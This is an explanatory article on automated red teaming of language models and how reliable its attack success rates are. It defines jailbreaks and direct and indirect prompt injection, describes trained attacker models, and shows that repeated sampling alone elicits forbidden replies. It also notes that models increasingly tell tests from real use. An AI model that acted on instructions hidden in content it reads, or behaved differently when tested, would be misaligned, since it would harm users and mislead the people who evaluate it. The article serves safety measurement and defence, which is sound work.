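# How much assurance do red-teaming reports from automated attacker models give?

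## How automated red teaming works and who relies on its reports

Automated red teaming uses one language model to attack another and find inputs that make the second model break its rules. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies and, increasingly, to act for a user by searching the web, reading e-mail or running code. Developers run these attacks before releasing a model, and specialist firms run them for clients. Both publish how often the attacks worked. Many readers of these figures are downstream deployers, organisations that build a product or service on a model someone else developed and must decide whether the result is safe for customers to use.

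Akamai's *GenAI Red Teaming* traces the term "red teaming" to military and cybersecurity exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences. In software, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, a team of human testers typically looks for as many ways as possible to break or hijack a system so that its makers can fix the weaknesses before release. Automated red teaming replaces the person who writes the attacks, and usually also the person who decides whether they worked.

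### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers use refusal training to make a model decline requests such as those for help with malware, because learning from text alone does not teach it to do so. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations that contain the desired reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to malicious prompts, and training makes replies like the safe ones more probable.

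Refusal training makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it, so many developers add guardrails around the model. Anthropic, for instance, runs its Claude Fable 5 model alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. A test can therefore target the bare model or the model with its guardrails. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the testing firm Scale AI, also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

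A jailbreak is an input that gets a target to fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker keeps the forbidden request the same but changes how it is presented, for example through rewording, fictional role-play or indirection. Wallace and colleagues test for jailbreaks on self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks.

A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides one with higher priority. A language model receives instructions from the product's developer, the user, and any text it reads while working. The model's developers rank these sources and train it to follow the higher-ranking one when they conflict. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction into the chat to override the product developer's rules. In an indirect injection, an outsider hides the instruction in a web page, e-mail or file, and the model acts on it while working for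 a user, who may never see it.

A prompt injection can succeed without making the model do anything harmful. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that replies in another language because a third party's text told it to. The same reply would be correct if the user had wanted it. A tester therefore has to know what the user asked for to recognise a successful injection, whereas the reply alone is often enough to recognise a successful jailbreak.

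### The testing loop

A shop that runs a customer-service assistant may want to test whether it will disclose one customer's address to another. Testing begins with a goal, here getting the assistant to disclose an address, and a criterion for deciding whether it has done so. People can write both, but a language model can produce them in bulk. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) start with a goal in ordinary language and have a large model generate specific instances of it, ways to disguise the request, and a scoring rubric.

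The tester also sets a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. In the shop's case, the attacker might control the body of an incoming e-mail but not the assistant's instructions. Wallace and colleagues reject any attack that breaks such limits, because a real attacker could not carry it out.

The attacker model then writes an attempt, and the tester passes it to the target. The target replies and, if it is an agent (a model that can use tools), also leaves a record of actions such as messages sent or files deleted.

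Next a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. For a narrow goal, the judge can be a few lines of code. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a function that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. Broader goals need a person, a trained classifier or another language model with a rubric. Many of these judges give a score on a scale, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. Beutel and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the reply at 0.5 or more in any category. Oathout and colleagues advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start.

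After the verdict, the attacker tries again. Depending on the set-up, it either starts afresh or revises its previous attempt using the target's reply. The tester decides how many attempts to allow.

Finally, the tester uses the verdicts to calculate an attack success rate (ASR). Papers use this name for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals with at least one successful attempt. When each goal gets *k* attempts, the second figure is the ASR@*k*.

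### Fixed lists, prompted attackers and trained attackers

In the simplest test, which needs no attacker model, a tester sends a fixed list of prompts to the target and counts the violations. Oathout and colleagues report that on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, the leading model with downloadable weights produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. A fixed list makes models easy to compare, but it goes out of date. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that developers may over-optimise for a static benchmark, so that a good score creates a false sense of security when new kinds of attack appear.

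A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to attack another model. In a *Nature Communications* study summarised in Financial Express' *Can AI hack AI?*, researchers instructed four reasoning models to attack nine others over conversations of several turns. A prompted attacker can adapt to the target's replies during a conversation, but its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change. It may also refuse to attack, so Beutel and colleagues used an attacker without safety training.

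A trained attacker is a model that has learned to attack through reinforcement learning. The developer runs the testing loop many thousands of times and uses the judge's score of the target's response to each attempt as a reward. As Beutel and colleagues outline it, training searches for the attacker that earns the highest average score across all goals. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the attacker's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely.

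The design of the reward affects how well an attacker learns. Padmakumar and colleagues give a low reward for output that contains no usable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high one for a success. This lets an attacker learn to produce usable attempts before it has broken the target. With this scheme they trained Qwen3-8B, a small safety-trained model, to attack more effectively than the same model given only instructions. The improvement extended to goals that were not in its training.

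The basic formula doesn't reward an attack for being realistic or for differing from the last one that worked, so training on success alone tends to narrow the range of attacks. Developers add terms to the reward to counteract this. The formula also has no measure of harm apart from the judge's score. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

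### From 2022 to the present

Before 2022, testers relied largely on attacks written by hand, which limited the number and variety of failures they found. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used a large language model called Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. Given only a one-line prompt, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them, or about 18,000, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Under the weakest penalty, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply. The chatbot and the classifier had not changed, so the tenfold rise came entirely from the attacker. Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to manual testing and cautioned against treating it as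 an exhaustive search.

Their attacker pursued one broad kind of failure at a time, using a classifier for that kind. Two years later, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first generated many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, and then trained an attacker to achieve whichever goal it received. This let them train attackers for indirect prompt injection, where no general classifier can recognise success. Their attackers were the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was the larger GPT-4 Turbo. They trained the attackers on injections in web pages and tested them on 1,102 new goals with injections in the output of software tools. A prompted attacker succeeded on 2% of attempts. The trained versions averaged between 32% and 42%, with considerable variation between training runs.

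Laboratories now train such attackers at large scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning to search for exploits in the company's browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Skye and Eam's *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system that uses the company's Claude model to search autonomously for jailbreaks and design better safeguards.

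### Who reads the reports, and for what

A deployer may receive red-teaming results from several sources. The developer of the underlying model usually publishes its own in a system card, which describes how it tested the model before release. Outside laboratories also publish results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, covers four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both kinds of report cover the model as its developer supplies it, before the deployer adds its own instructions, data and tools.

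A deployer can also commission or run a test of its finished product. Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations* (2026) gives one vendor's description of such a service. The tool attacks a company's own agent over several turns, adjusts its tactics, retries as often as the customer specifies, and produces a report for "both engineering and compliance teams".

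Engineers want a red-teaming report to identify faults they can fix, while compliance officers want it to give them grounds for saying that the product is safe enough. HackerOne says in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that developers use red-team findings for both purposes, to "improve or validate" their guardrails.

The older purpose of red teaming is to find vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them. Anthropic gave American and British government testers early versions of its classifiers, and used the vulnerabilities they found to strengthen the classifiers. Developers of agents do something similar on a larger scale. They keep every prompt injection that works and retrain the agent on the collection, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

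The other purpose is to provide evidence that a model's safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its ASL-3 deployment standard, which applies to models with more dangerous capabilities, presents results from human red-teamers and automated evaluations in a chapter on how effective the safeguards are. The next chapter considers whether they are sufficient overall. A deployer who cites a low attack success rate in a launch decision makes a smaller version of the same argument.

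A test can help engineers repair a model but provide poor evidence that the model is safe. Perez and colleagues observe that generated attacks need not be perfect so long as a few among thousands or millions elicit harmful behaviour. This holds for repair, because each success points to a fault and engineers can ignore the failed attempts. In an argument for safety, the failed attempts are the main evidence, because readers use them to infer how the model would respond to attacks that nobody tried. The judge's errors also affect the two uses differently. An engineer who investigates a false alarm loses some time, but a success that the judge misses lowers the published success rate, and readers cannot detect the error from the rate alone.

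Deployers have limited power to demand better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that most initiatives to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. It also finds that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

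### An invented report

The following report is invented, and its numbers don't come from any real model or firm. A testing firm runs an attacker model against a target model for a company that plans to build a product on the target. A judge model scores every attempt. The company receives the resulting counts and has to decide whether to launch.

| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
| Goals | 500 |
| Attempts on each goal | 10 |
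| Attempts in total | 5,000 |
| Attempts the judge counted as successful | 25 |
| Goals with at least one successful attempt | 20 |

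## What an attack success rate measures and when two can be compared

An attack success rate of 4% means that one attacker succeeded on 4% of one set of goals, according to one judge. Readers usually want to know something wider, such as whether the target is safer than another model or than its predecessor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often give no sound basis for such conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, presented the paper in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Position papers argue for a view, but this one also contains new experiments.

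### The quantity behind the rate

Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using these figures to estimate survival among all the patients who might receive it. Statisticians call that unknown quantity the estimand and the figure from the trial the estimate. The doctor also assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of which treatment is better, regardless of side effects and cost.

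An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. Its estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, which has no definite value until someone specifies three things:

- the success criterion, which settles which replies count as violations;
- the distribution of goals, meaning which forbidden outcomes attackers pursue and how often each comes up;
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

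Chouldechova and colleagues call the three together a probabilistic threat model. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts on one goal into a single verdict.

A test only approximates the first two items, using a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals. For the shop's customer-service assistant, the criterion might be that a reply reveals another customer's address. A judge that searches replies for postcodes would approximate this criterion but miss an address given without a postcode.

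On this account, two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands must bear on the claim. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately estimate its own estimand. Confidence intervals don't show whether either requirement is met, because they account only for chance variation in the sample.

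A precise definition of an unsafe reply can still fail to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply this rule and get the same rate, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety. Most jailbreaking studies use a more reasonable definition, treating a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests, but researchers increasingly question that one too.

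### Rates per attempt and per goal

In the invented report, the success rate depends heavily on the rule for combining attempts. The judge counted 25 of 5,000 attempts as successful, a rate of 0.5% per attempt. At least one attempt succeeded on 20 of the 500 goals, a rate of 4% per goal. Both rates are correct and come from the same data, but the second is eight times the first. If one firm published only the per-attempt rate and a competitor published only the per-goal rate, they would appear to have tested very different models, even if their results were the same.

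A reader can't calculate one rate from the other without knowing how the successes were spread across the goals. With ten attempts on each goal, 25 successes could have come from as few as three goals or as many as 25, so the rate per goal could have been anywhere from 0.6% to 5% when the rate per attempt was 0.5%.

Such differences appear in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, which gives both rates for prompt-injection tests by Shade, an attacker tool from the testing firm Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario, a set task in which the attacker tries to cause one harmful action. The rows below are for models without additional safeguards. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

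| Target and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, with thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, without thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |

The first two rows have almost the same success rate per attempt. In coding, about 45 successes came from 13 scenarios, a third of the scenarios tested. In computer use, about 15 successes all came from one scenario, so engineers may have had only one fault to fix. In the last two rows, whether thinking appears to help depends on the measure. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on more attempts with thinking than without it, but in fewer scenarios.

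The rate a deployer needs depends on the attacker in the threat model. If an attacker sends the same e-mail once to each of a thousand customers' assistants, the rate per attempt gives a rough idea of how many the attack would work on. If the attacker keeps trying against one assistant, the rate per goal is the better guide, provided the test allowed about as many attempts as the attacker could make. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't make many attempts without being more likely to be detected.

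A success rate per goal means little without the number of attempts, because each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed. In the same system card, attackers broke Opus 5 with thinking in 11 of 129 browser scenarios, a much smaller share than the 13 of 40 in coding. But the browser attackers had ten attempts per scenario, while Shade had 200 in coding, so we can't conclude from these figures that the browser agent is safer.

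### Two attack methods reported at 0.89 and 0.31

Huang and colleagues (2023) made this kind of mismatched comparison when they tested two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that theirs was more effective.

GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues then took one response from the target for each request, and the judge evaluated it. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the target selects words, without changing the request. The researchers drew eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one.

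The figure of 0.31 therefore estimates how often a single response is a success, while 0.89 estimates, in effect, how often at least one of 392 responses is. The second description is a simplification because a scoring model was used instead of letting the judge see every response, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the rate only modestly.

If each response independently has probability *p* of being a success, the probability of at least one success in *k* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. If these values held for every request, the same target would score 1% by the rule used for GCG and about 98% by the rule used for Generation Exploitation.

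An attacker who can easily draw 392 responses may well care about the 0.89 figure. The error is comparing it with a single-response rate and crediting the difference to the method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 chances, using 392 of the 500 strings it produces as it runs. The published figures don't show which method would have the higher success rate in that test.

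### Repeated sampling without any attack

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the high score came from varying the settings and how much from the number of responses. They used the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and the same 100 requests as Huang and colleagues, and drew 49 responses to each request under every combination of settings. These models are far behind current ones, so the rates are not evidence about systems on sale today, but the experiments expose a flaw in method that could affect a test of any model.

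For the 13B model, the single-response success rate stayed at around 0.2 at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. If "vulnerable" refers to a single response, the 13B result partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The 7B result contradicts it less clearly, because that model's single-response rate rose more noticeably with randomness.

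The explanation lies in how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose that under one setting, the target always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while under another it complies one time in five with each of the 100. With a single response to each request, the success rate is 20% in both cases. With 49 responses to each, where one compliant response counts as success, the rate is still 20% under the first setting but almost 100% under the second. The effect was milder in the Llama models. More random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it, which made at least one success in 49 responses much more likely for those requests.

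A further experiment gave reason to doubt that elaborate jailbreaks had achieved much. Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 jailbreaking methods on eight models, counting a request as broken if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. For their baseline, they sent each request unaltered and took only one response, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model, drew 50 responses to each at a highly random setting, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%.

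The 0.83 came from a different judge, so it can't be compared directly with those scores, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies. Even so, a baseline of one response was plainly too weak for methods that had 50 chances. They recommend that anyone who claims an improved attack under an any-of-*k* rule should show that it beats sending the unaltered request *k* times. The same check would help a deployer interpret a trained attacker's results. If plain repetition does nearly as well, the rate mostly reflects the target's inconsistency, and a customer with no special skill could produce the same failures.

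Readers often can't make such corrections themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found many ambiguous definitions of ASR in the papers they reviewed, and the accompanying code often didn't include the calculation. Researchers also use terms inconsistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which any of several attacks succeeds, and others for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. Ten attacks that each succeeded on a different tenth of the goals would score 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

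A reader can recalculate a rate under another rule only with detailed records of individual attempts. The company in the invented report has only totals. It can work out the rates per attempt and per goal, but not how many goals the attacker achieved on the first attempt, so it can't compare its result with a published single-attempt rate.

### Harmful requests that broke no policy

A comparison can fail even when the two estimands match, if the test measures one of them badly. The list of requests is one source of error. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large providers such as OpenAI and Google. Models complied with many of these requests without any jailbreak. The single-response rate ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across the models, and it reached 0.8 or more in categories such as adult content.

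Some of these requests were harmless. One in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and it is hard to see what policy an answer would break. In the political category, Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the wording of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

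This check was small and relied on its authors' own reading of the policy, and several borderline cases depend on how broadly one reads "facilitate". It is still enough to undermine the conclusion that the models were especially vulnerable on politics. Harmless requests raise an ASR because a well-behaved model should answer them.

A list of goals can also lower the rate. If 250 of the 500 goals in the invented report were so crude that every current model refuses them, removing them would raise the rate per goal from 4% to 8%. A deployer can't rule this out from the counts alone, and would have to read a sample of the goals.

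The same problem affects tables that break results down by type of harm, which deployers may use to decide where a model needs extra safeguards. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the adult-content requests were easier to get through. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison would make sense if the tester drew both sets of requests from what users ask a deployed system, because it would then show which kind of violation happens more often in ordinary use.

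The judge is the other main source of error. If it makes more mistakes on one target's replies than on another's, two equally safe models can receive different scores.

### What one success can prove

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Red teaming can also provide what they call an "existence proof", an example showing that a certain failure is possible. This requires no distribution of goals and no rule for combining attempts. If the shop's assistant discloses a customer's address even once, that shows it can, however the tester chose the attack.

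In the invented report, each of the 25 successes is an existence proof once someone has read the reply and confirmed that it is a violation. It shows the company something the target will do under the conditions of the test. The 480 goals without a success are not existence proofs, and any conclusion from them depends on the measurement conditions that an existence proof doesn't need.

### Comparing one developer's models over time

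Some of these objections concern comparisons between research groups that used different judges, requests and rules. A single developer can keep all of these fixed and change only the target. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), said that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper instead sets the two requirements, so ASRs from a developer's own series of tests could in principle be comparable.

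Developers change their tests. Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores did little to distinguish them. The replacement, built by Gray Swan with government institutes and model developers, uses attacks that people submitted in public competitions. This benchmark also changed between the July 2026 system card and the next one, published in September for Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows the results for two models that appear in both cards, tested with thinking and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

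| Test | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, competition attacks, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, Shade in coding, successful attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Opus 5, Shade in coding, scenarios broken | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, Shade in coding, successful attempts | 0.31% | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 5, Shade in coding, scenarios broken | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

The first row has a fairly clear explanation. Between the two cards, the competition benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on. When one of these classifiers flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer in place of the model under test. The September figure therefore comes from a different set of attacks on a partly different system.

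The rise in the coding test is harder to explain because the numbers of scenarios and attempts stayed the same. An error Gray Swan found in its earlier runs doesn't explain it, since the error affected runs labelled "without thinking" and the table shows runs with thinking. The switch to Opus 4.8 may be responsible, because Shade had succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against that model in July. A change in the attacker's training could also have raised the rate, and the rates alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

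Comparing scores across the two cards can mislead a deployer. On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% within 15 attempts and Opus 5 scored 4.8%, so Fable 5.1's rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's. Comparing Fable 5.1's September score with Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would make the risk look half as large instead. Anthropic made the like-for-like comparison possible by running Opus 5 again on the new test, and any developer that revises a test can do the same.

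Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. They give the example of a developer that trains a new model on data that includes the test questions. The score improves, but it no longer measures the same thing. Red teaming is especially prone to this problem because developers deliberately retrain their models on the attacks that worked. If they then repeat those attacks, a lower rate confirms that the model resists them better, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle attacks it hasn't encountered.

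Success rates can be hard to compare even when the attacker is the same. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones. Shade is therefore fitted to the weaknesses of the earlier models. In July, its success rate in coding was 7.03% against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was among the models Shade trained on, part of that gap may come from this fit. By the measurement argument, the two rates would then estimate different quantities, because one would describe a direct attack and the other an attack transferred from earlier models.

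Anthropic recognises this asymmetry in the competition benchmark and no longer reports results there for models that took part in the competitions, because people had tailored attacks to them. With a trained attacker, testers could instead train it afresh against each new model, using the same method and computing budget. The attacker would then differ between tests, but Chouldechova and colleagues hold that comparable measurements don't require identical procedures. For example, measuring toxic language in Canada requires different tests in English and French, under one shared definition. The resulting success rate would estimate how well a new model resists someone who has practised on it, as anyone can once the model is on sale. Two such rates could support a claim that one model is harder to attack than its predecessor at a stated budget, so long as the judge is equally accurate on both.

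## How much a report with no successful attacks can prove

If no attack in a test succeeds, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the attack success rate but can't conclude that the rate is zero. A target that fails once in a thousand attempts would show no failures in about 90% of tests of a hundred attempts each.

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, regardless of how the others turn out, the probability of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability reaches 5%. It equals one minus the *n*th root of 0.05, or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for complications that haven't yet occurred in a trial, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).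 Engineers use a similar method, zero-failure testing, to decide how many test runs without a failure would demonstrate a given reliability, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains.

If all 520 attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million attempts of the same kind would produce about 5,700 successes. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. A tester would need about three million failed attempts, with no successes, to lower the limit to one in a million.

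Anthropic's July 2026 system card reports that professional red-teamers' attacks failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, when the company's strongest safeguards were on. If the scenarios are independent, the upper limit on the share that such attacks would break is 2.3%. The older Opus 4.8, with the same safeguards, failed in one scenario. A system with a true failure rate of one in 129 scenarios would still show no failures in 37% of such tests, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance. The attacks were strong enough to break 81 of the 129 scenarios on Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

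### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

The 95% in these limits means that a tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular target's rate is below the limit can be different, because it also depends on what the reader had reason to believe before the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift such a belief. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and readers can check the derivation with a calculator, but its assumptions deserve more scrutiny.

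Kaur starts with two hypotheses. If risk is elevated, a share *p* of attempts succeed. If risk is acceptable, the share is smaller by a factor *r*, which makes it *rp*. Kaur usually sets *r* at one half, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A reader begins with some odds of elevated against acceptable risk. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. For a clean result in *n* independent attempts, the ratio is

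[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, a target with a harm rate of 0.1% would show no successful attacks 59% of the time, and a target with a rate of 0.05% would show none 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.77, so a reader who began with even odds between the two rates would still put the probability of the higher rate at 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts with no successful attacks would be enough to divide the odds by ten, lowering that probability from 50% to 9%.

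The difference comes from how many failures the riskier target should have produced. If that target fails on 1% of prompts, it would average between four and five failures in 458 prompts, so a test with no failures would be surprising. If it fails on 0.1%, it would average only about one failure in every two tests of 520 prompts, so a test with no failures would be likely with either target.

Rearranging the formula gives approximately −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)] as the number of attempts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ. The table below gives Kaur's figures for *r* = 0.5, with the elevated rate at the head of each column.

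| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a deployer needs depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the threshold from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay deployment unnecessarily. If a company considers the first mistake a hundred times worse and starts from even odds of elevated risk, it should deploy only if the evidence reduces those odds to one in a hundred.

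Kaur assumes a tester could feasibly make at most 100,000 attempts. If the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, even 100,000 attempts with no successes can't produce a twofold reduction. At that rate, an attacker making a million attempts would still succeed about 14 times. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

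This threshold depends little on how safe the safer target is. If that target never failed, the threshold would only halve, to about 0.0007%. The scoring rule matters more, because a stricter judge that also counts borderline replies raises the measured rate and can make a category of harm testable again. The evidence then covers borderline replies as well as serious ones, which may not be what the deployer wanted to know.

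The 0.77 figure also applies only to the choice between two low rates. A reader who feared a rate of 5% can dismiss that possibility after 520 clean independent prompts, because a target with that rate would produce a clean result about three times in a trillion. Whether a clean result is informative therefore depends on which rates were plausible beforehand and which would be unacceptable in use.

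### One failure compared with none

A test of 520 prompts might instead produce one failure. The riskier target is 1/*r* times as likely to fail on any given prompt, but it is less likely to get through the other 519. Multiplying the two effects gives the likelihood ratio for one failure:

(1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ⁻¹

The table shows the results of both formulas for 520 prompts with *r* = 0.5. Factors below 1 favour the safer hypothesis, and those above 1 favour the riskier one.

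| Elevated rate | Factor for a clean result | Factor for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.995 |

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. By this measure, a clean result and a single failure give equal evidence when the harm occurs at a rate of about 0.13%. For rarer harms, the failure gives more evidence, and at 0.001% it gives over 250 times as many bits. With 100,000 prompts, the two give equal evidence at a rate of about 0.0007%.

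Kaur also reports that at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because Kaur's table gives the size of each shift but not its direction. Above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, since the riskier target should have failed several times. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the riskier hypothesis only when the rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

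A single successful attack still shows that the target can produce a certain output. If the attack is reproduced, it multiplies the odds that the target can produce that output by one over the test's false-positive rate, so by 20 if that rate is 5%. A test that finds no successful attacks hardly changes those odds when the output is rare.

### Eight test suites measured against the thresholds

Kaur then compares the thresholds with eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. If the true harm rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, it needs nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. At that rate, a target would produce a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench (520 prompts) and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts).

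Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, a test using AdvBench would detect the difference 23% of the time, and a test using the largest suite would detect it 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time.

Kaur's calculations take only the size of each suite and assume the same harm rates for all of them. Two of the suites don't try to elicit harmful behaviour. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore best read as a table of what tests of various sizes could show.

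A larger suite would also help little if its prompts were unlike those the product will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that they don't represent ordinary use, which is expected of adversarial prompts. They may or may not resemble what attackers send, because Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without some reason to think they resemble real attacks, a limit calculated from benchmark prompts doesn't apply to a deployed product.

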